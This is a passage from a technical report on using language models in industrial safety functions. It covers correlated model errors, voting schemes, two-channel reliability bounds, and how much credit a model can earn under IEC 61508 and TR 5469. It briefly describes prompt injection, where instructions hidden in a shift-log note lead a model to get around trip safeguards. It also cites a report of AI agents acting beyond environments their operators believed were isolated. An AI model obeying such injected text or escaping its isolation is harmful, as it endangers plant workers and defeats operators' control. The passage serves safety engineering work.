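or 0.03%, which is within the SIL 3 limit. Now suppose half of each channel's errors have a shared cause, such as an old calibration note that misleads all three. The shared cause makes the vote fail in 0.5% of overpressures. Each channel also has a 0.5% error rate of its own, and two of these separate errors coincide with a probability of about 3 × 0.005² = 0.000075. The total is

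0.005 + 0.000075 ≈ 0.0051

or 0.5%, only half the error rate of a single channel. Going from three channels to five hardly changes this.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two channels, either can close the valve | Three channels, two must agree | Five channels, three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Half | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
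| All | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Three voting channels would get below the 0.0028 allowed for the model in the pressure trip only if no more than about 26% of their errors had a common cause.

Two channels that can each close the valve are slightly better at closing it when needed than a majority vote among three, but they cause more false trips. If each channel wrongly answers "close" in 1 of 10,000 calls, and these errors are independent, two such channels cause about 2 false trips in 10,000 calls, while a vote among three causes about 3 in 100 million.

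### The common-cause factor

Reliability engineers call the share of dangerous failures that affect all channels at once the common-cause factor, or beta factor (β). If each channel fails with probability p, the vote among three fails with probability

PFD ≈ βp + 3 × ((1 − β) × p)²

For hardware, a common cause might be heat that damages every circuit in a cabinet. According to Interoperable Europe's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-6:2010*, Annex D of the standard provides a method for hardware-related common causes. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, describes how assessors determine β by scoring answers to 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes. A single β doesn't distinguish between a cause that disables two of three channels and one that disables all three, so the method in SINTEF's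 *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* adds a correction for the voting arrangement.

More recently, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of β for software in digital control systems. Three copies of one repeatable language model that receive the same input have a β of 1, so voting among them does not reduce their error rate. β would be 0 if all the errors came from independent random draws and every overpressure were equally difficult.

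Engineers can measure where the overlap falls between these extremes by giving every channel the same simulated overpressures and counting the shared misses. The estimate will be rough, because a channel that misses 1% of overpressures misses only about ten in 1,000 tests.

Channels can fail together even if they have no fault in common. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Suppose an old calibration note is present in 2% of overpressures. Three models each miss half of those, at random and without influencing one another, and no others, so each has an error rate of 1%. Any two of them both miss with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 50 times the 0.0001 expected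 if their failures were independent. At least two of the three miss in half of the cases with a note, so a majority vote fails in 1% of overpressures, as often as a single model.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones should therefore reduce errors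 but may increase the share they have in common.

These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of β. When the only possible answers are "close" and "hold", two wrong models always agree. The relevant figure for the trip is how often both models are wrong about the same overpressure.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this directly, by having 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. On average, two models' written answers both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The probability that both are wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

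P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two error rates are equal and small, the second term is close to ρ × p, so the correlation is roughly the common-cause factor for the pair. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for written answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found correlations of 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy and 0.80 between repeated runs of the best model. The table applies these correlations to two channels that each miss 1% of overpressures.

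| Channels | Correlation | Both miss the same overpressure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Two open-weight models (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.0026 |
| Two models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 0.0043 |
| Two runs of one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 0.0080 |

A second run of the same model would remove only about a fifth of the missed trips, while a different model might remove more than half. The first pair of models just meets the limit of 0.0028, but an assessor shouldn't rely on that. These correlations come from benchmark questions that models often got wrong, and nobody knows the correlation for rare errors on a plant.

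The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a vote among three will fail either. With a correlation of 0.42 and an error rate of 1%, the probability that the vote fails could be as low as 0.0043, if all shared errors affect all three models. It could be as high as about 0.013 if each shared error affects only two, and voting would then be worse than using one model.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal numbers instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated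 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a small benefit from choosing models for their diversity. Groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9.

Large groups have the same problem. Chen gave 330 competition maths questions to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote could have got those right. At least one model was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model failed on the same ten. Voting can also fail on two-answer questions, because a majority can be wrong even though some models will pick the right option by chance.

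Some of these shared failures may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the question was flawed. An engineer who measures overlap should therefore check every shared failure by hand.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes alone did not show which one. A plant with one clearly better model should probably not let two weaker ones outvote it.

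Another option is to have a second model check the first. If the checker can close the valve but can't hold it open, this is the two-channel arrangement in the table, and the checker helps only with errors it doesn't share with the first model. The correlation between their errors may be higher than 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

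They also describe a check that needs no answer key. Engineers could ask each model separately whether the pressure is above 12 bar and whether it is 12 bar or below. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the software could close the valve. In the experiment, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The check can't detect the error if both models consistently accept the same frozen reading.

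### Programs written by different models

Engineers tried the same idea with ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-warning program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

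Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial check on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs shared a geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

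Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average falls to about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of that. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

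### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made an error on 1 in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

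The researchers used a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. For every move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

If the model gives the right answer with probability q, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right one with probability

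1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q)^k)

With q = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about 1 in a billion, or about 1 in 1,000 for the whole puzzle. These figures assume that the answers are independent. To test this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But during the full run, a few moves had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the suspicious answers reduced the number of repeated errors.

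Several features of the puzzle made this possible, and the pressure trip has only some of them.

| The puzzle | The pressure trip |
|---|---|
| Every call included a correct strategy | Nobody has written down how to weigh every kind of note against the alarms |
| Every call included the position of all the disks | A frozen transmitter can hide the real pressure |
| Each step had one right move in a fixed format | The answer is also simple, "close" or "hold" |
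| The right move was the most likely answer | A misleading note may make "hold" more likely |
| The steps were similar, so a sample showed the error rate | Rare situations may have very different error rates |
| The system could keep asking until one answer was ahead | The answer must arrive within 50 seconds |

The fourth feature is the most important. In the earlier temperature example, the model answered "close" with 98% probability in most overpressures, but with only 40% probability in the 1% of cases with a confusing note. A single answer gave a PFD of 0.026. Repeating the question until one answer leads by three votes almost eliminates the scattered errors, but it raises the failure rate with a confusing note from 60% to 77%. The PFD is then about 0.0077. Requiring a longer lead raises the PFD towards 0.01, the same as at temperature zero, because the vote settles on "hold" almost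 every time there is a confusing note.

Rewording the question could make the errors less similar, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest it for harder tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving each run a different reasoning strategy didn't help on competition maths, and that using a better model improved the score far more. If a plant wrote down a complete strategy for each decision, an ordinary program could follow it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of their puzzle.

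### Diversity in TR 5469

Clause 10.2.4 of TR 5469 covers redundancy. It lists repeated computation with voting, groups of neural networks that decide together, and N-version designs, in which developers train several models separately so that they are unlikely to fail on the same cases. To reduce shared systematic failures, it recommends combining redundancy with diversity, which can come from:

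- different development teams, training data or rules for labelling the data
- a different formulation of the problem
- different kinds of AI
- different hardware, sensors or self-checks

A plant that buys general-purpose models can control only some of the items on this list. It can choose two suppliers, but it usually can't find out how much training data their models share. But it can give each channel its own pressure transmitter, preferably of a different type. This addresses the frozen reading, which would cause any model to err.

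The clause gives no value for β, sets no minimum amount of diversity, and leaves open whether diversity measures are suitable for choosing the members of a group. If a safety argument relies on redundancy, TR 5469 suggests demonstrating by simulation that the networks have no common-cause failures. No finite test can rule out such failures, and the measurements above suggest that language models usually have some.

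Testing the whole group as one system is more practical. If three voting models handle 1,069 independent, realistic overpressures without a failed vote, the result supports a PFD below 0.0028 at 95% confidence, whatever the correlation between the models. The group needs as many tests as a single model, but it is more likely to pass if voting lowers the failure rate.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

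Littlewood and Rushby found a two-channel arrangement in which engineers can multiply two probabilities despite the problem of shared difficulty. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no design fault. Either channel can shut down the plant. The arrangement is modelled on the protection system at Sizewell B and its hard-wired backup.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would fail. Then

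PFD of the pair ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would trip the plant.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so once p_A is known, it gives no further information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

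For the vessel, A could be a language model that misses 5% of overpressures, and B a fixed limit of 12 bar with a 1% chance of containing a design fault. The bound is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

If two language models each miss 5% of overpressures and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both would miss the same overpressure about 2.2% of the time. This is about nine times the 0.25% given by the same multiplication, which assumes that the errors are independent.

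The bound holds only if either channel can close the valve alone, so the model must have no way to hold it open. The 0.01 must also be the probability that B has any dangerous design fault, which is different from a PFD of 0.01. An assessor can't obtain this probability by counting failures, because a single failure in the final tests proves B imperfect and the engineers then have to replace B. The evidence has to come from a precise specification, thorough analysis and, if possible, a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for suitable software, but had no practical experience of assessing them. In a later paper on two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

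The bound also leaves out hardware failures and causes common to both channels, such as a shared transmitter or a wrong pressure limit in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the common causes:

PFD ≤ C + p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 0.00001, p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, which gives a total of 0.00002, half of it from common causes. If the model and the fixed limit shared a transmitter that was frozen in 1 of 500 overpressures, C would be at least 0.002 and the total would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0025. Both channels also share the inlet valve, and its 0.0022 would bring the trip's total to 0.0047, just below the target of 0.005.

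Most of the risk reduction comes from the simple channel. The fixed limit reduces risk by a factor of 100 and the model by a factor of 20, for a total factor of 2,000. With separate transmitters and 0.0028 available for the decision, the model could miss 28% of overpressures and the pair would still meet its limit. But if the chance of a fault in the fixed limit were 10% instead of 1%, the bound would be 0.005 even with a model error rate of 5%, which is more than the 0.0028 available.

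Even the model's factor of 20 comes partly from the pessimistic assumption in step 2. A faulty fixed limit would probably still catch most overpressures. If it missed 1 in 100, the fixed limit's average PFD from design faults would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 without the model, which is already lower than the bound of 0.0005 for the pair.

To claim p_A = 0.05 at 95% confidence, the plant would need only 59 realistic tests without a failure, but it would still have to justify using a model that nobody can analyse. It would also lose the main reason for wanting the model in the trip, which was to prevent needless shutdowns during calibrations, because the fixed limit closes the valve whenever its transmitter reads above 12 bar. The model's own false alarms would cause additional shutdowns.

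## Deciding whether the model belongs inside or outside the safety function

An assessor can first assume that the language model always fails in the worst way its connections allow, and then calculate how often the vessel would burst. If the rate is no more than 5 bursts in a million years, the plant doesn't depend on the model, and the model is outside the safety function. If the rate is higher, the plant relies on the model to reduce risk, and the model is inside the safety function even if the engineers don't call it that.

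In the original design, the model can hold the inlet valve open above 12 bar. Its worst failure is to answer "hold" every time. The trip would then never work, and the vessel would burst 0.001 times a year, 200 times the tolerable frequency. If instead a fixed limit meets the whole target by itself and the model can only close the valve early, the burst frequency stays tolerable even in the model's worst failure.

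This leads to four possible decisions.

| Decision | The model's role at the vessel | Evidence the plant needs | Result for the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Makes the trip decision alone, to SIL 2 | A miss rate below 1 in 360, systematic capability for SIL 2, a frozen version, its own transmitter | Reject |
| Credit up to a factor of 10 | Closes a valve as a separate layer, beside a fixed-limit trip built to SIL 1 | A miss rate below 1 in 10, independence from the cause and from the trip, timely answers, control of changes | Possible to argue, but not worth claiming |
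| Influence without credit (level C) | Adjusts the gas flow, beside a fixed-limit trip that meets the whole target | A limit on how many demands the model causes, and no way for it to alter or delay the trip | Acceptable if ordinary software limits its commands |
| Complete segregation (level D) | Summarises old alarm logs on an office computer | No path to the equipment or the trip, including through people's decisions | Acceptable |

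### Full credit

The main obstacle is that the model would need a systematic capability grade for SIL 2, and there is no published method for giving a general-purpose model one. The error rate is a lesser obstacle, because a leading model might well miss fewer than 1 in 360 overpressures on a simulator.

Doubt about the evidence also matters more when the target is strict. Suppose the model passes enough tests to support a PFD of 0.0028, but the assessor sees a 5% chance that the tests don't resemble real overpressures and that the model would fail on the real ones. The probability of failure is then

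0.95 × 0.0028 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.053

or about 19 times the limit. The assessor would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the tests were realistic before the claim could hold at all. With a fixed limit, an engineer can remove most of this doubt by reading the program.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the principles of conventional safety engineering. Those principles require a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured.

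In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", where engineers build a system that stays safe around an untrusted model. They argue that systems built mainly from a language model can't be dependable without external checking. Further training removes many harmful answers, but a model has a huge number of very rare defects.

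Rare defects are hard to remove through testing. If a model had 1,000 defects, each causing a missed trip in one of every million overpressures, together they would give a PFD of 0.001. A series of 1,069 tests would expose about one of them, and correcting it would lower the PFD by only a thousandth of its value.

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice is easiest to follow where a simple guard exists, as it does for pressure. They accept that a guard for a task such as recognising people in images may itself have to use AI, and should then differ from the system it checks. The assessor then faces the original problem again, and has to decide how much credit the guard deserves.

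Government agencies have also advised against giving language models this role. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries. It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

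The guidance is voluntary and comes from security agencies, not safety regulators. The agencies give no failure rate and don't distinguish between SILs, so their advice applies as much to a risk reduction factor of 10 as to SIL 3. "Almost certainly" leaves room for exceptions, but they don't describe any. They don't oppose all machine learning near the equipment, and they note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks that include keeping equipment in a known safe state. Language models usually run on business networks, sometimes with data copied from the plant.

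### What certifiers have approved

A certificate for a learned component in a comparable role would be useful evidence for full credit. The recent examples cover other things:

- In August 2026, the certification company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. It covers the management processes of a research and development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng.
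- Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* describes a voluntary mark from another certifier. Its first uses include software that saves energy by optimising automatic sliding doors, and driverless vehicles that move goods within a site.
- A supplier's notice in the trade magazine Computer&Automation advertises a certified development environment for safety software with AI support, for functions up to SIL 3. The certificate is for a tool that engineers use at their desks.

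None of these gives a SIL to a learned component that makes safety decisions in operation. Certifiers may have approved such a component elsewhere, most plausibly a small one with a narrow task, but that would be little evidence about a general-purpose model reading operators' notes.

Person detection is probably the most promising area for a precedent, because the task is narrow and testers can repeat it. DGUV (2026), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has a test principle for person detection systems that applies from 1 February 2026. It refers to standards for object detection on earth-moving machinery and for pedestrian test dummies. A test principle specifies what a laboratory should check, but it doesn't mean that any particular detector has reached a SIL.

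Railway engineers have tried to match safety functions that have a SIL to the properties and metrics of machine learning. Researchers on safe.trAIn (2025), a driverless train project that needs a perception system to detect people on the track, call this "challenging". Their system at least has one defined task, unlike a general-purpose model.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that certain international standards explicitly forbid AI, so in some sectors there is no decision to make. An assessor in nuclear power or aviation, for example, should check the applicable standard before testing a model.

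### Credit up to a factor of 10

The case for giving the model limited credit starts from the tenfold risk reduction that process plants already claim for an ordinary control system or an operator's response to an alarm. A frozen model with its own transmitter, documented instructions and restricted access could meet many of the same conditions. It would need only 29 failure-free tests, and a large company might have enough records of real overpressures to check that the tests were realistic.

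Limited credit is also less sensitive to doubt. With the same 5% chance that the tests are misleading, the model's PFD rises from 0.1 to

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

so the plant gets a factor of about 7 instead of 10. If the model turned out to be worthless, the vessel would burst ten times as often as the company tolerates. That is a serious mistake, but a much smaller one than the factor of 200 that follows when a worthless model makes the whole trip decision.

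Supporters also compare models with people. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) replied to a member who objected to language models in critical control systems such as a car's steering. Jones answered "The same can be said about humans" to each of the member's two points, that no prescribed measures exist for evaluating a language model's safety integrity and that its behaviour is a mystery even to its creators.

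Plants claim credit for operators even though nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning, which is a fair answer to the objection that nobody can inspect the model's. But operators are usually assumed to have a PFD of 0.1, so treating a model like a person supports a risk reduction factor of about 10 and gives no reason to claim SIL 2.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a threshold. They write mainly about military uses of general-purpose models, and want those models to meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems, citing the SIL table as an example. They argue that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. They also argue that safety is about the harm a system can do, so a model that takes over a person's job should still face the standards for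 technical systems.

Models fail differently from people, but a missed overpressure does the same damage either way, so the difference doesn't by itself make 0.1 the wrong figure. It does make tests of a model less informative. A supervisor who has watched an operator handle ten alarms has a reasonable idea of how that operator will handle the next, because the supervisor has years of experience with people. A model may handle the same ten and then fail on the next because a technician wrote "PT in cal". A company that installed the model on 30 vessels would also have the same weakness on all of them, while 30 operators would probably have different weaknesses.

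Khlaaf and Myers West also discuss who should set the threshold, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society's decision-makers to judge which are acceptable. Likewise, the company's risk policy and its regulator should determine the tolerable burst frequency at the plant. A model's inability to meet that target doesn't justify relaxing it.

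A plant that still wanted limited credit should define where the credit applies. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system should behave properly. For the vessel, it could list the permitted instruments, the highest number of simultaneous alarms, the language of the notes and the types of work they may mention. Ordinary software could check these conditions before each call and close the valve if any failed. The 0.1 would then cover only the situations the engineers had tested, although a note can still meet all these conditions and mislead the model.

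The credit would let the plant build the fixed-limit trip to a PFD of 0.05 instead of 0.005. It isn't enough for the model to have its own transmitter, however, because both layers would normally close the same inlet valve. With tests every three months, the valve has a PFD of 0.0022. That leaves 0.0978 of the model's 0.1 and 0.0478 of the trip's 0.05 for everything else. The two layers together have a PFD of

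0.0022 + 0.0978 × 0.0478 ≈ 0.0069

which is nearly 40% above the target of 0.005. The plant would have to install a second valve for the model or improve the trip.

Buying a second valve for the model would make little sense, because the same money could improve the ordinary trip. Pressure is easy to measure, and engineers already know how to build a fixed-limit trip to SIL 2. Giving the model limited credit for risk reduction makes more sense when no simple instrument can detect the hazard, such as a dangerous combination of maintenance jobs that appears only in written permits, and the alternative may be a tired person reading the same permits. Even then, a model that receives credit is at usage level A1, so its engineers would first have to show that it belongs in class II for that task. No current standard allows this credit, and the cybersecurity agencies advise against it.

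### Influence without credit

Leaving the model outside the safety function doesn't make it harmless. Suppose it adjusts the gas flow to increase production and runs the vessel closer to its limit. The pressure now passes 12 bar twice a year instead of once in ten years. The trip and the relief valve work exactly as before, but the vessel bursts

2 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0001

times a year, which is 20 times the tolerable frequency.

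| Demands on the trip | Bursts a year with a trip PFD of 0.005 | Compared with the tolerable frequency | Trip PFD needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 0.000005 | equal | 0.005 (SIL 2) |
| 0.5 a year | 0.000025 | 5 times | 0.001 (SIL 2, at the edge of SIL 3) |
| 1 a year | 0.00005 | 10 times | 0.0005 (SIL 3) |
| 2 a year | 0.0001 | 20 times | 0.00025 (SIL 3) |

At two demands a year, the trip also leaves low demand mode, and the engineers have to use the hourly limits. The tolerable frequency allows 0.000005 / 0.01 = 0.0005 trip failures a year, or about 5.7 in 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 3 range. The inlet valve, which was acceptable in a SIL 2 trip, seizes at a rate of 2 in a million hours. That is 35 times the tolerable rate and meets only SIL 1, so the valve is no longer suitable.

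The hourly figure is somewhat pessimistic here because it counts every seized valve as a failure to stop an overpressure. Technicians who test the valve every three months would find most seized valves before the next demand. Multiplying the demand rate by the valve's PFD is more realistic, but gives 2 × 0.0022 × 0.01 = 0.000044 bursts a year from the valve alone, nearly nine times the tolerable total.

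The plant could prevent most of the extra demands by limiting what the model can do. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a supervision function, in which conventional software allows only commands within a safe range. If such a limiter qualifies for a factor of 10, it would cut the extra demands from 1.9 a year to 0.19, for a total of 0.29. The trip would then need a PFD of about 0.0017, which is still SIL 2, but testing the valve every three months would no longer be enough. Monthly tests would lower the valve's PFD to about 0.0007 and leave 0.001 for the transmitter and controller.

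The limiter has to act before the pressure reaches 12 bar, because the vessel doesn't respond instantly. If the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar a second and the inlet takes 10 seconds to close, the limiter has to start closing it at 11.5 bar. For more complicated equipment, engineers can calculate the margin with barrier functions, a method from control theory for finding a region the system can't leave even under the worst permitted commands.

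A wide margin can make the model pointless. TR 5469 warns that simple limits may restrict an AI component so much that it just imitates the limiter. If the vessel normally runs at 11.4 bar, the model has only 0.1 bar to work with. The plant must then either give up some production for safety or spend more on the trip.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI-based controllers can run industrial robots safely. Most industrial robots still follow fixed programs and can't adjust to variations in materials or production.

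TR 5469 appears to give conflicting advice about class III models at level C. Its classification table offers no adequate methods for them, but the report also suggests redesigning a system to separate its risks from the AI's influence, which it describes as a conversion to level C. Engineers can reconcile the two by claiming only that the model can't cause more than a certain number of demands while the limiter works, not that it is good at controlling the gas. Conventional methods can support most of that claim, so class II is much easier to defend for this model than for one that decides whether to trip.

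Operating experience can support the rest. If a vessel runs for 18 months without a demand, the plant can rule out a demand rate of two or more a year at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year, it needs 30 years without a demand, or one year without a demand on 30 similar vessels running the same frozen version of the model. The control room should record every demand and return to conventional control if demands become more frequent. CISA likewise advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to systems without AI.

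The model must also have no means of changing the trip's limit, bypassing its transmitter or delaying its signal. This matters most for agents, which can send commands to other software. CISA warns that attackers may manipulate AI to get around safety measures, for example through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. A note in the shift log could contain such an instruction. If the model can change the trip's settings, the calculation for level C no longer applies, because one command could both raise the demand rate and disable the trip.

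Engineers could use the model only to close the valve early, which would avoid the extra demands from poor flow control. False alarms would then be the main problem. CISA points out that they can distract operators and lead to human errors as well as lost production. The vessel must also be restarted after every unnecessary closure, so engineers should check whether restarts can cause an overpressure.

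The plant should first ask whether it needs a language model. CISA recommends checking first whether an established technology would do the job. The model was meant to avoid a shutdown while a technician calibrated the transmitter. A second transmitter could keep the trip working during calibration, with a timed bypass on the first, and engineers already know how to assess both measures.

### Complete segregation

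For level D, TR 5469 gives as examples a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, and a hypervisor, which keeps programs apart on one computer. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network, so the AI never has lasting access to that network, and recommends one-way transfers when data goes to a business network.

At the gas plant, a one-way link could send a copy of the alarm log to an office computer every night. The link should be physically unable to carry anything back, since a firewall depends on somebody configuring it correctly. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that AI agents had acted beyond environments their operators believed were isolated in 2026. An assessor should therefore ask for a test of the separation, not just a network diagram.

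A model can also affect the trip through people. Suppose the office model's monthly summary of maintenance records includes the claim that the inlet valve never sticks. If a manager relies on this and reduces valve tests from four a year to one, the valve's PFD rises from 0.0022 to 0.0088. The trip misses its target of 0.005, even though the model never sent a signal to the plant. Because the summary indirectly affects the safety function, the model is at level C. For the model to stay at level D, the plant needs a rule that safety decisions are based on the original records, and managers have to follow it.

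### Human approval of the model's advice

Many companies would have a person approve the model's action before it moves a valve. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and expects operators to add context and catch errors. It also warns that operators may rely too heavily on AI and lose the skills to work without it, and that problems can escalate before anyone notices. CISA gives no measurements of how many errors human approval prevents.

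Much depends on which action needs approval. Suppose the model misses 5% of real overpressures, and an operator who has come to trust it notices only 30% of those misses. The operator also rejects 10% of the model's correct "close" recommendations, or approves them too late. If the valve closes only after approval, the PFD of the decision is

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.13

This is worse than the model's 0.05 without approval. If "close" instead takes effect immediately and only "hold" needs approval, the operator can no longer block a correct closure, and the PFD falls to 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. So approval should apply to "hold", the recommendation that lets the hazard continue.

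Even 0.035 is far above the 0.0028 available for the decision. To get down to 0.0028, the operator would have to catch about 94% of the wrong "hold" recommendations. If the model correctly recommends "hold" once a week, during calibrations and other false readings, and wrongly recommends it in 5% of overpressures, a wrong recommendation comes about once in 200 years. The operator would see about 10,000 correct recommendations for each wrong one, so approval would soon become a habit. CISA tells owners to make the same kind of comparison, between an AI system's false positives and how often true positives occur.

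The model and the operator also have only 50 seconds between them, far less than the 15 minutes that Bridges and colleagues usually require before crediting an operator. Under that rule, the operator's approval could earn no credit on this vessel, so the fixed limit has to close the valve without waiting for anyone.

Approval is more useful for slow decisions, such as whether to accept a new setting for the gas flow, because the operator has time to compare the model's advice with evidence that the model didn't use. An operator who looks at the same frozen reading of 9 bar will probably make the same mistake as the model. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The operator could walk to the vessel and read a mechanical pressure gauge that isn't connected to the control system.

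A plant can also measure how well approval works by inserting simulated wrong recommendations into the operators' normal work. Showing a catch rate of 94% at 95% confidence would take about 52 drills without a miss, spread over everyone who might be on shift. Regular drills would make wrong recommendations more common and probably keep operators more alert, so the measured rate would apply only while the drills continued.

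## Using a model to design and program a safety function

A language model can affect a safety function without running at the plant. Engineers might ask one to list the vessel's hazards, choose the trip's integrity level, write its program or write its tests, and then install an ordinary controller with a fixed limit. These uses are at levels B1 and B2 in ISO/IEC TR 5469. Engineers have weeks to check the model's work, whereas a model inside the trip has 50 seconds to answer. But any mistake they overlook stays in the trip.

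### Tool classes

IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes by how their errors could reach the finished system. The definitions and conventional examples below come from *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation from the certification company UL Solutions. The last column applies the definitions to a language model.

| Class | Effect of the tool's errors | Conventional example | Use of a language model |
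|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The output can't contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Text editor, requirements tool | Drafting a hazard list, suggesting an integrity level |
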